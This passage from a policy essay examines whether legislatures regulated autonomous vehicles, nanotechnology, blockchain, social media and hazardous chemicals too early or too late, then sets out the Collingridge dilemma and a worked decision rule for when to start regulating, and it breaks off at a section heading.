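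These numbers are still far below the forecasts that legislators heard. Most published predictions put autonomous vehicles at 10 to 25% of all American vehicles by 2030, or at least 25 million. S&P Global Mobility counted about 2,500 Waymo taxis in November 2025 and expects autonomous models to make up about 0.5% of new car sales in 2035. A ministry that planned around the old forecasts would have expected falling petrol-tax revenue and large numbers of unemployed drivers by now.

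The effect on safety looks good so far. Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, told senators that Waymo's cars had a fifth as many injury-causing crashes as human drivers would have over the same distance on similar roads. Peña is Waymo's chief safety officer, though the company uses a peer-reviewed method for the comparison. There is less evidence on deaths, because American drivers are involved in only a little over one death per 100 million miles. Over the nearly 200 million miles that Waymo had driven by then, they would normally have been involved in two or three, too few for a reliable comparison.

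### Congress in 2026

Nine years after the first SELF DRIVE Act, Congress is considering another bill of the same name. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), the bill would set safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles, and let companies build cars without manual controls. Waymo's industry group supports it and unions oppose it. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of these vehicles.

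A House subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her name and voted against it, but she predicted that a bipartisan law would eventually pass (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The bill had gone no further by June, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket, but the full committee had approved a broader car-safety bill by 48 votes to 1. Disagreement over how much power to leave with the states probably explains much of the difference.

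Waymo wanted Congress to put the new rules into the next highway law, which must pass eventually because it pays for roads. The House version includes a framework for driverless trucks, but a different committee handles car safety. Congress could not agree on the highway law in time, so it extended the old one until 11 December 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). No Congress has ever replaced that law on schedule. In September the Transportation Department published a strategy that promised the first federal safety standards for how well automated vehicles drive.

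### What the early laws were good for

California's permit system has probably done more good than any other early measure. Companies there need permission to test, then to carry passengers without a driver, and then to charge them. The state was able to stop Cruise in 2023 by suspending its permit. In August 2026 it approved Waymo's expansion to cover 18 counties. Permit holders must also report to the state, so outsiders know that 48% of the miles Waymo drove in California last summer carried no passenger, and that it reported 201 collisions of any severity, or six per million miles. The federal government has no data as detailed on how driverless taxis behave in ordinary use.

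Insurance rules that extended existing law have also lasted. Arizona's 2018 executive order required autonomous vehicles to follow the same insurance laws as other vehicles, a rule that works for any kind of car. Rinehart thinks fears about liability were overblown, because product liability law already covered cruise control and its successors.

Other laws needed changes once the cars arrived. A 2017 Texas law let driverless cars operate without a state permit and stopped cities from making their own rules. In 2025, with driverless taxis operating in Austin, the legislature began requiring companies to get state authorisation before running a commercial service. The District of Columbia allowed autonomous vehicles on its roads and then moved to regulate them more strictly. In California, police could not ticket an empty car that broke a traffic rule because it had no driver. A law passed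 in 2024 fixed this with effect from July 2026. The 2017 Texas law had avoided the problem by treating the owner of the driving system as the driver.

Trucks are now going through the same process. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes states drafting rules amid public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing to deployment.

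None of the six topics Agrawal and colleagues used covers the hazards that have since caused the most trouble, although a law on testing or commercial use may contain a clause about them. The early laws missed each hazard for a different reason.

Waymo's cars have failed to stop for school buses, which led to a federal investigation and changes to the software. Every state already required drivers to stop for a school bus that was letting children off, so legislators did not need to pass a new rule. Federal recall powers gave regulators the way they needed to detect the fault and make a company fix it across its whole fleet.

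Blocked emergency vehicles are a stronger case of neglect. Maxwell (2026) reports in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* that Waymo's cars have delayed emergency crews, worsened large traffic jams and driven through construction zones. Some of this was foreseeable. RAND published a report in 2020 on what police would need to deal with autonomous vehicles, and California's 2018 rules for driverless cars required a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. But a plan for one stopped car is little use when a power cut disrupts many at once, as happened in San Francisco. This problem hardly arises until a city has hundreds of the cars.

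Rules for remote staff were harder to write in advance. Waymo's cars send requests for help to remote staff when the software cannot work out what to do. They sent 161,824 requests in California between July and September 2026, or about four for every 100 rides. A law written in 2016 might have ignored remote help, or made the service pointless by requiring a remote worker for every car. Because the state collects these numbers, legislators can now ask sensible questions about training, response times and how many cars one person may assist.

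### Wasted effort or cheap preparation

One argument that states wasted their effort is that many legislatures wrote rules for a service their voters still cannot buy. Waymo's public service covered 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Those cities are in six or seven states, but 43 states had passed a law or issued an order on self-driving cars by 2022.

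Welcoming laws also did not determine which states got self-driving cars. Waymo's first three commercial markets were Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, although Arizona regulated lightly and California required permits at every step. Difficult engineering and high costs explain the delay better than regulation, which many in the industry told researchers was the largest barrier to mass deployment. The promised cars failed to appear even in states that had invited them, and Waymo's ridership grew tenfold without a federal law.

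Transport committees could have spent less time on self-driving cars, which didn't yet exist, and more on drunk driving, where the harm was certain and the remedies were well known. About 41,000 people died on American roads in 2023, and alcohol was involved in about a third of the deaths.

However, most of the early measures cost very little. A task force takes a few officials' time, a short insurance clause takes less, and few states spent much money. A permit law was reasonable for any state that saw even a modest chance of driverless taxis within ten years, and California's proved useful. Most testing could have gone ahead without new laws, so the better defence of the early work is that it gave some states a way to monitor the cars and stop them.

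In 2016 legislators had good reason to doubt the carmakers' timetables, because the people setting them were raising money, but no reason to expect driverless taxis to cause traffic jams. By 2023 San Francisco's fire department was complaining publicly that the taxis were getting in the way of its crews. In July 2026, a few weeks after Waymo's cars jammed streets in San Francisco on the Fourth of July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill on how driverless cars should behave around emergencies. Legislators had once acted years early, but this bill came late, three years after the fire department's complaints, when the cars had already spread from a few cities to more than a dozen.

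## Nanotechnology, blockchain, social media and hazardous chemicals

The arrival of driverless cars can be measured by counting taxis, but few technologies leave such a clear record. Nanotechnology, blockchain, social media and hazardous chemicals are harder to judge. The questions are the same for each: what people forecast, what governments did, what happened, and what the effort displaced. The last is the hardest to answer because committees don't record the topics they didn't hold hearings on.

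### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where materials can behave differently than they do at larger scales. In 2000 American officials projected that within 10 to 15 years it would affect products worth $1 trillion worldwide. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, published the figure in a 280-page report in 2001. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* complains that few people read the whole report, but the headline number went into articles, business plans and grant applications as the size of a "nanotechnology market" rather than the value of products nanotechnology would affect.

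President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2003 with the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which authorised money for research. Most of this attention was promotional. Nanotechnology's share of federal research spending rose from 0.39% to about 1.5% by 2008. Including the 2026 budget request, the initiative's funding since 2001 comes to nearly $47 billion, according to Harper, in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*

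Whether the nanotechnology market reached the forecast trillion dollars depends on whether analysts count the full price of a product or only the value of its nanoscale part. The consultancy Cientifica explained that if a $100 dose of a drug contained 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, its forecast included the full $100, a thousand times the value of the nanomaterial. Lux Research's method would count the full price of every Chevrolet Impala because one component contained nanoparticles.

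Several later estimates differ widely depending on whether they count whole products or use a narrow definition. *Nanotechnology in the Energy Sector* (Flynn, 2012) gave Lux's estimates for 2009. Lab Manager's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available* reported on a survey, promoted by the NSF, that counted whole products. BCC Research's *Nanotechnology* (2014) used a narrow definition, as did a 2010 report with the same title, which Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) praised for its restraint.

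| Source of the figure | What analysts counted | Year | Worldwide sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn | Nanomaterials only | 2009 | $1 billion |
| Nanowerk | Nanomaterials only | 2009 | $9 billion |
| BCC Research | Nanotechnology products, narrowly defined | 2013 | $22.9 billion |
| Flynn | Whole products | 2009 | $223 billion |
| Lab Manager | Whole products | 2013 | More than $1 trillion |

If whole products count, the forecast came true two years early, which would be a success even under the strict dating rule used in studies of old forecasts. Under the narrow definition, the market in 2013 was about a fortieth of that size. Even analysts who counted only nanomaterials differed by a factor of nine for the same year.

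The narrow forecasts were not always more accurate. Lux expected sales of pure nanomaterials to reach $3.6 billion by 2010. Flynn, a Lux analyst, later put them at $1 billion in 2009 and expected them to stay below $3 billion through 2015. But the 2010 report that Nanowerk praised was close. It forecast a $26 billion market for 2015, and BCC Research estimated the 2014 market at about the same size.

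Neither method measures what the public research money achieved. A count of whole products includes phones and cars that people would have bought anyway, as well as older technology relabelled as nanotechnology. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review ordered by Congress, reported Lux's estimate that nanotechnology accounted for $158 billion of sales in 2004. But 92% of that came from established materials and processes, such as high-strength alloys and computer chips whose features had shrunk below 100 nanometres. The reviewers could not verify the basis for Lux's estimates. Chips also made up about half of Cientifica's forecast of $2.95 trillion by 2015, the highest at the time.

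Harper, who founded Cientifica, now calls the trillion-dollar forecast a trap and recalls that the firm was already describing the phrase "nanotechnology market" as close to meaningless in 2003. The forecast was for 2015. In June of that year, the Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Nanotechnology* (2015) that revenue and market-share data were not available for judging the field. It instead used research spending, papers and patents, which measure effort better than results.

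Congress also responded to a fear of self-replicating machines. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined tiny machines that copied themselves until they consumed everything around them, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The 2003 act required the National Research Council to do a one-time study of responsible development, and the first two subjects Congress listed for it were self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release.

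For people who worked with the new materials, it mattered more whether inhaling very small particles would harm them. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh reported that long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in mice much as asbestos fibres do. Safety research got a small part of the budget. Roco (2011), the National Science Foundation (NSF) official who helped to found the initiative, put it at 4% of the initiative's spending in 2011 and 7% of the 2012 request, or about $150 million. The NSF planned to spend $28.96 million on safety research in 2014, also nearly 7% of its nanotechnology budget.

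The study of self-replicating machines was probably not a serious mistake. A single study is an inexpensive response to a remote danger, and the wording of the act also allowed the reviewers to examine toxicity. The stronger criticism concerns the research budget, which in 2011 included $24 for everything else for every $1 for safety. The right ratio is hard to say, because much of the other research was basic science with no product to test. But there was already concern about particles in 2004, when Britain's Royal Society set out the uncertainties alongside the opportunities.

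Some of the useful work was too dull to appear in forecasts. Harper co-founded NanoSight, which made instruments for measuring particles in liquid, and argues that nobody can sell, regulate or safely handle a material they can't measure. An international standards committee set up in 2005 has since published 118 standards. Nobody knows what else the $47 billion would have funded, and part of it probably went to chemists and physicists who would have won grants for similar work under another name.

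### Blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, so no single owner can secretly rewrite it. Bitcoin, the first widely used digital currency, runs on one. By 2016, promoters expected the technology to do much more than support digital money. Delaware's governor said smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out a deal when its conditions are met, would cut costs and reduce risk. In 2017, Illinois launched an initiative to "redefine the relationship between government and the citizen", according to Brookings' *Blockchain and U.S. state governments*.

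State legislators took up blockchain quickly. The Digital Chamber's *New Report Card Measures State Legislatures' Support for Blockchain Tech* (2019) counted 64 blockchain bills in 2018 and 237 by 16 May 2019. The Chamber, a trade association, had published a toolkit for legislators just before the 2019 sessions began. One of its main suggestions was that each state set up an office to support the technology, and legislators in 11 states introduced bills to create something similar.

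Only 55 of the 237 bills (23%) supported the toolkit's concepts. The Chamber presented this as a success, but a legislator could have written such a bill without seeing the toolkit, and many bills on the subject predated it. The Chamber was also measuring its own influence, so it had reason to count generously. The toolkit probably shaped some bills, but most of the surge must have had other causes, such as the rise in cryptocurrency prices in 2017 and competition between states for companies.

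The total also combines laws with opposite aims. Han and Ganapati (2019), in *Blockchain Legislations in the U.S. State Governments*, found that 37 states had considered blockchain bills by 2018 and 21 had passed them. They judged most of the early rules on digital money to be restrictive, with Wyoming the main exception. Their preliminary results suggested that the political motives for passing cryptocurrency laws differed from those for passing laws on record-keeping, contracts and research. Almost all the attention to blockchain outside digital money was promotional.

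By September 2019, 24 states and Puerto Rico had passed at least one blockchain law, according to JURIST's *A State Legislator's Guide to Blockchain*, a commentary by a law student. The laws created task forces, legally recognized blockchain records and contracts, stopped cities from regulating the technology, or encouraged state agencies to use it. The guide sensibly recommends expiry dates, because laws on technology go out of date quickly. But it also describes a blockchain as "essentially a more secure form of internet", when it is a kind of database that runs over the internet. A legislator who relied on the guide's description would have expected blockchain to affect far more of the economy than it could.

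The laws on contracts were probably the least useful. Nine states, including Arizona, Ohio and Tennessee, amended their electronic transactions laws to cover blockchain. But federal and state laws on electronic signatures already applied to any technology, so contracts that were valid under the new wording had probably been valid before. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, called the changes unnecessary and detrimental. The Digital Chamber, an industry association whose members the laws were meant to help, also objected that the inconsistent wording had made it harder for companies to operate nationally.

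Counting the blockchain contracts people signed afterwards would therefore be a misleading way to judge these laws, since the laws did not make those contracts possible. Public services are easier to judge because officials can count the users. In November 2018 Ohio's treasurer let businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin. Fewer than ten had done so by October 2019, when the next treasurer suspended the scheme. West Virginia tested a blockchain voting app for residents abroad. Fewer than 150 people used it in the 2018 general election, and the state dropped it in 2020 after researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that attackers could alter votes.

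Defenders of the early work can reply that digital money did eventually need regulation. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise a steady price, usually one dollar. In May 2022 a stablecoin called TerraUSD, which relied on trades in a companion token instead of a reserve of dollars, collapsed, and investors lost about $40 billion. In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers of payment stablecoins to back every token with cash or other safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and to publish their reserves each month.

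The reply is a good defence of the states that regulated digital money from 2014 onwards, and of the officials in more than ten states who warned the public about investing in it. It is a much weaker defence of the bills on contracts, task forces and government records, which would not have protected anyone who held TerraUSD. Legislators acted early on blockchain in general but late on stablecoins, where people stood to lose money. Most of the bills took little staff time, so they may not have displaced much other work, but they let states look innovative without examining what customers were being sold.

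### Social media

In 1998, six years before Facebook started, the US Congress required websites aimed at children, and others that knew they were dealing with a child, to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from anyone under 13. Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 or over in 2006. A social media company that asked for a date of birth and accepted whatever a child typed could usually say it didn't know the child's age, so the law gave companies a reason not to find out.

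Legislators were slow to respond to evidence about how companies used personal data. In December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data collected from Facebook users without their knowledge. The story had little political effect until March 2018, when a former employee described the work in detail. Facebook then estimated that Cambridge Analytica might have obtained data on up to 87 million people. Members of Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, over two days in April, but five years later the United States still had no general privacy law.

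The European Union was better prepared. Its officials had proposed a general data protection law in 2012, and the law took effect in May 2018, two months after the scandal broke. The scandal gave regulators public support just as they gained the power to issue large fines. No comparable bill was near passage in Washington when the policy window opened.

Evidence about children's mental health came later and is harder to interpret. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. This figure is compatible with harm to many adolescents, though people who think the danger is exaggerated often cite it. If social media lowered the well-being of one adolescent in fifty by nearly half a standard deviation (a common measure of how much people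 differ) and had no effect on the rest, it would explain about 0.4% of the variation. In a country with five million adolescents, 100,000 would be harmed.

The same figure could also reflect no harm, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. A comparison of American colleges avoids part of this problem, because Facebook reached them at different dates between 2004 and 2006 for reasons that had little to do with their students' moods. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found in 2022 that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived. This is fairly strong evidence that early Facebook harmed some students, but the students were adults and the site had no endless feed of short videos.

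In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released some of the company's research. In one survey, about a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram, which Facebook owned, made them feel worse. The survey recorded what girls believed and didn't compare them with girls who stayed off the app, so it can't show how much harm the app did. But it showed that the company had reason to investigate further, which outsiders had not known.

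In November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, about a week after the government introduced the bill. Since December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep younger people from holding accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parents can't consent on a child's behalf, and neither children nor parents face penalties. Teenagers can still watch many public posts without logging in. The law therefore limits their access to some features, such as personal messages and feeds based on an account's history, more reliably than it limits their access to content.

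Researchers still dispute the evidence that would show whether the law came eighteen years late or was an overreaction. Legislators didn't need certainty to act, because the possible harm was large and they can repeal an age limit. Their choice of measure is easier to criticise than their timing. An age limit controls who may join, but users aged 17 or 40 face the same feeds and data collection as before. A committee that spends its year debating the right age has less time to consider how platforms design feeds and collect data.

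### Hazardous chemicals and alleged false alarms

Governments usually made the opposite mistake with hazardous chemicals and materials, acting too late. In 1898 a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. In 1924 workers making a lead additive for petrol in New Jersey died of poisoning, but the United States did not end the additive's sale for road cars until 1996. The early warnings did not establish the full danger, and a ban in 1898 would have been hard to defend. But inspectors needed far less than a century to measure dust and count sick workers.

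The European Environment Agency collected such cases in two volumes, published in 2001 and 2013. It asked contributors to the first to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" instead of modern hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That standard is fair for each case, but hindsight still affects the choice of cases. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) consists mostly of "false negatives", in which people gave a warning and nobody acted in time. Starting from known disasters leaves out similar warnings that came to nothing.

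The editors saw this problem and, for the first volume, invited industry representatives to suggest "false positives", precautions that later proved unnecessary, but found none strong enough to include. The year-2000 computer problem was one candidate for later study. The second volume has a chapter on false positives, which updates *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

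Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found 88, most of them from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", a probability of at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. They sorted the cases using reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization, or published research where no such review existed.

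| Their verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists have not settled the matter | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Governments took no regulatory action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

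The often-quoted figure of four false alarms in 88 is therefore correct, but it doesn't mean that the other 84 alarms were justified. Only 32 cases had a clear verdict of real risk or false alarm, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. If all the unsettled risks later proved harmless, and governments had regulated all of them, the count would be 36 false alarms against 28 real risks. Hansen and Tickner chose not to count doubtful cases as false positives, but a critic could as reasonably leave them out of the calculation altogether.

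Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers also called some risks real without evidence of harm. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and statistical links between an exposure and a disease as proven causes. Cox argues that these criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real. The objection is serious because it affects the 28 cases that look most secure. But it can't discredit all 28, which include lead-like hazards such as mercury in fish, as well as second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

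The definition also excludes alarms that did harm without leading to a rule. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case was put in the "no regulatory action" group, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell. False alarms of this kind are important for a legislature deciding whether to hold a hearing about a feared risk.

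The way the list was compiled could bias the result in either direction. The critics who compiled it were looking for false alarms, so the fact that only four were real is good evidence that they accused regulators too freely. But they also wrote about famous disputes, including global warming and the ozone layer, where evidence of harm was strong and opponents had money to spend on denying it. They would have missed unnecessary rules on obscure products, which affect only a few firms. The study is therefore a useful test of the critics' claims, but it can't show what share of precautionary rules are mistaken.

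Hansen and Tickner go further, concluding that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their evidence does not support the comparison because they searched for false positives and filtered them with a strict definition, while the agency's editors picked the false negatives by hand. Nobody knows how many cases either method missed.

### Swine flu and other false alarms

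The four genuine false alarms show how a reasonable precaution can go wrong. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Scientists knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had reached patients before the large outbreaks. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying he "would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it".

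The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had recorded 107 cases and six deaths. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and probably about as much again on more than 4,100 lawsuits.

Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what scientists knew. The case for making the vaccine was strong, but the case for giving it to everyone immediately was weaker. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never openly discussed this, apparently because the director of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would take too long. That was a serious objection, and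 the 1957 experience supports it. But new evidence arrived while officials could still change course. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms.

Of the other three false alarms, one was a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. In the second, American regulators required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the same process does not occur in people. In the third, regulators kept tight limits on food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, for years after reviews had found the food safe to eat. The saccharin and irradiation mistakes did limited harm because consumers had alternatives. They are the only two of the 88 confirmed as false alarms about the kind of product or process that technology committees deal with,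 and two cases are too few to support general lessons about emerging technology.

One case that didn't qualify may be more useful to legislators. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which can kill quickly, so a ban would have exchanged one danger for another. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the harmful reaction. Inspectors monitored the plants and gave technical help to those that fell short. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no confirmable levels of the chemicals. The rule reduced a plausible risk and left bacon on sale, though critics still describe the episode as a baseless scare.

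### Why some attention came early and some late

Much of the early attention was promotional. Policymakers needed only a plausible promise to support nanotechnology or blockchain, and the people making the promise had figures and suggested wording ready. Research grants and clauses on electronic signatures met little opposition because hardly anyone stood to lose from them. Protective measures generally had to wait for proof of harm. Asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, and by the time doctors could count the victims, builders and manufacturers depended on the material. People who lost money in a stablecoin had no association to prepare figures and wording for policymakers.

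The early protective measures fit this explanation too. Congress passed its children's privacy law before social media companies existed to oppose it. Officials acted within months on swine flu because the feared harm would also have come within months, and they could cite the 1918 pandemic. Early protection seems easier when the danger is fast and familiar or when the industry is still small. The industry's small size also helped states that regulated self-driving taxis before the companies had many passengers.

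These four cases cannot show how often legislatures are too early or too late, because they were chosen and all four are famous. Technologies usually become famous because of large promises or visible harm. Estimating a rate would require a random sample from a list of everything legislators could have attended to at a given date, including the dull subjects. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) did something similar for a different question in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They drew 100 risks at random from 2,878 distinct risks in published lists and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated each one from 1970 to 2004.

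Building the list alone took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year. Other scholars had used well-known cases to argue that Europe was more cautious than America, or the reverse. Hammitt and colleagues found no significant average difference between the two across their random sample.

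## When to start regulating an uncertain technology

Legislators can't prevent delays like the one over asbestos just by resolving to act sooner, because acting sooner means acting on less information. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to decide what to change, and by the time the effects are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive.

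*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could still have altered its design cheaply, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but so much depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

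### Ways round the dilemma

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and fix cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he thought make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He studied them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

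Many technologies have few of these features and stay easy to correct even after they spread. When Waymo's taxis failed to stop for school buses, the company could change the software in every car, but asbestos already inside walls has no comparable fix. The dilemma is therefore much milder for some products than for others, and a committee can often tell early which kind it is dealing with.

Croy makes two further objections. First, prediction comes in degrees, and people are rarely either ignorant or certain of a technology's effects. The electric car was a new product in 1990, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Second, correctability costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a developer needs some idea of how likely and how bad the mistakes will be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge thought impossible. This objection probably means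 that Collingridge's remedy is not a complete answer, and it suggests that a committee has to work with rough probabilities.

### Comparing this year with next year

Committees tend to debate whether a technology needs regulating at all. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, observes that adopting a policy next year, or the year after, is also an alternative to adopting it today. Comparing adoption dates is easier because most of the costs and benefits are the same either way and cancel out.

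If a regulation takes three years to write, pass and enforce, starting work now protects people from the start of year four. Waiting a year to start delays that protection until the start of year five, so the only effect of waiting is that people are unprotected during year four.

What they lose in year four depends on whether the harmful capability has arrived by then. If the chance of its arriving in any one year is h, the chance that it stays away for four years running is (1 − h)⁴, and the chance that it has arrived is 1 − (1 − h)⁴. For a lead time of T years, the committee should start now if

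[1 − (1 − h)^(T+1)] × L > K

L is the yearly loss that the regulation would prevent once the capability exists, and K is the benefit of waiting a year. K includes staff time freed for other work, the costs that firms avoid that year, and the value of anything the committee learns while waiting.

Let L be $20 million and K be $5 million. The table gives the expected loss from a year's delay, in millions of dollars.

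| Lead time | 10% chance a year | 5% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 6.9 (start now) | 3.7 (wait) |
| One year | 3.8 (wait) | 2.0 (wait) |

The start-now rule assumes that h is constant and that the full loss begins in the year the capability arrives. In practice, firms have to build products and people have to use them, which took many years with self-driving cars, so L should be the loss expected at the level of use likely in year T + 1. The rule also ignores discounting. A rate of 4% a year reduces the 6.9 to 5.9, which is still enough to justify starting, but a rate above about 8% would reverse the answer.

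L includes only the loss that a regulation would prevent, so a grave danger that no law could reduce has an L of zero. A decision to wait lasts only a year. The committee will reach the same decision next year if nothing changes, but it may not if h rises or the lead time gets longer.

### Faster regulation in place of better forecasts

In the three-year row of the table, the decision depends on whether the yearly chance is 5% or 10%. Given the record of institutional forecasts, few committees could tell which it is. In the one-year row they don't need to, because waiting is right either way.

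The break-even chance, above which the committee should start, falls as the lead time grows. It is about 13% a year for a lead time of one year, 7% for three years, 4% for six and under 3% for ten. The European Union's data protection law took six years from proposal to enforcement, while Australia's age limit for social media took about one year from bill to enforcement. By these figures, a legislature that needs six years should start work on dangers less than a third as likely as those that would justify starting in a legislature that needs one.

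A shorter lead time also limits the damage when a forecast is wrong. If a committee waits and the capability arrives that year, people go unprotected for that year and for the lead time. They lose up to $80 million if the lead time is three years and up to $40 million if it is one.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes agile regulation and early prediction as two separate ways out of Collingridge's dilemma. The arithmetic suggests that each can partly replace the other, but only partly, because a fast legislature still needs to know whether the chance is nearer 10% or 20%. Haste also has drawbacks, as when Australia's parliament had only about a week to improve its bill. Governments can cut the lead time more safely by drafting laws early or by giving regulators general powers, such as product recall, that also apply to things not yet invented.

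### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of learning more before making an irreversible commitment. The OECD traces the idea in environmental economics to work published in 1974. Option value can be large enough to reverse the result of an ordinary cost-benefit test.

In an example from Pindyck, a policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of a long-lasting pollutant and bring expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours adopting it at once. Each tonne does $20 of damage a year now, but in ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. A government that waits ten years and acts only if the figure is $30 does $87 million better on average than one that acts now, because half the time it avoids spending the $2 billion.

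The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the pollutant disappears from the environment half as fast, more of the damage done during the wait is permanent, and adopting now is better by $162 million. If the possible damage figures are instead $0 and $40, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million. The wider range favors waiting only because of the low outcome. If the damage proves high, the government adopts the policy either way, but if it proves to be zero, waiting has avoided a larger mistake. More uncertainty can therefore be a reason to wait, although many people assume the opposite.

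Pindyck's policy is expensive to undo because firms have already bought the equipment, whereas legislators lose little by abandoning a draft law. Option value is therefore a strong reason to delay enforcement but a weak reason to delay drafting. A committee that treats these as one decision will tend to start too late. Early drafting would also have helped legislatures use the short windows in which they can pass anything.

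### Several technologies and one staff

Committees don't have enough staff to apply the start-now rule to each technology separately, so they also need a ranking. The obvious ranking, which puts the most severe danger first, can waste effort.

Suppose a committee has 12 staff-months available. Because staff time is now a fixed limit, K, the savings from waiting a year, no longer includes it. Assume the remaining savings are $2 million in each case. The gain from starting now is then the expected loss from a year's delay minus $2 million.

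| Technology | Inputs | Gain ($ million) | Staff-months | Gain per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe but unlikely | L = 100, h = 3%, T = 3 | 9.5 | 12 | 0.79 |
| The earlier example | L = 20, h = 10%, T = 3 | 4.9 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Modest and fairly likely | L = 15, h = 20%, T = 1 | 3.4 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Dull and already harmful | L = 6 | 4.0 | 3 | 1.33 |

A committee that ranks by severity spends all 12 months on the first technology and gains $9.5 million. One that ranks by gain per staff-month works on the other three and gains $12.3 million. The second committee ranks the dull product first, even though its yearly harm is the smallest in the table, because the harm is certain and the remedy takes little work.

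Severe dangers don't necessarily belong at the bottom of the ranking. If the yearly chance of the severe one were 4% instead of 3%, starting on it would gain $13.1 million, more than the other three together. A ranking that depends on the difference between 3% and 4% is only approximate, so a committee might spend a month or two finding out what would make the severe danger cheaper to prepare for. Because projects can't be divided freely, it should check which combination fits its staff as well as reading down the last column.

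### Where the start-now rule breaks down

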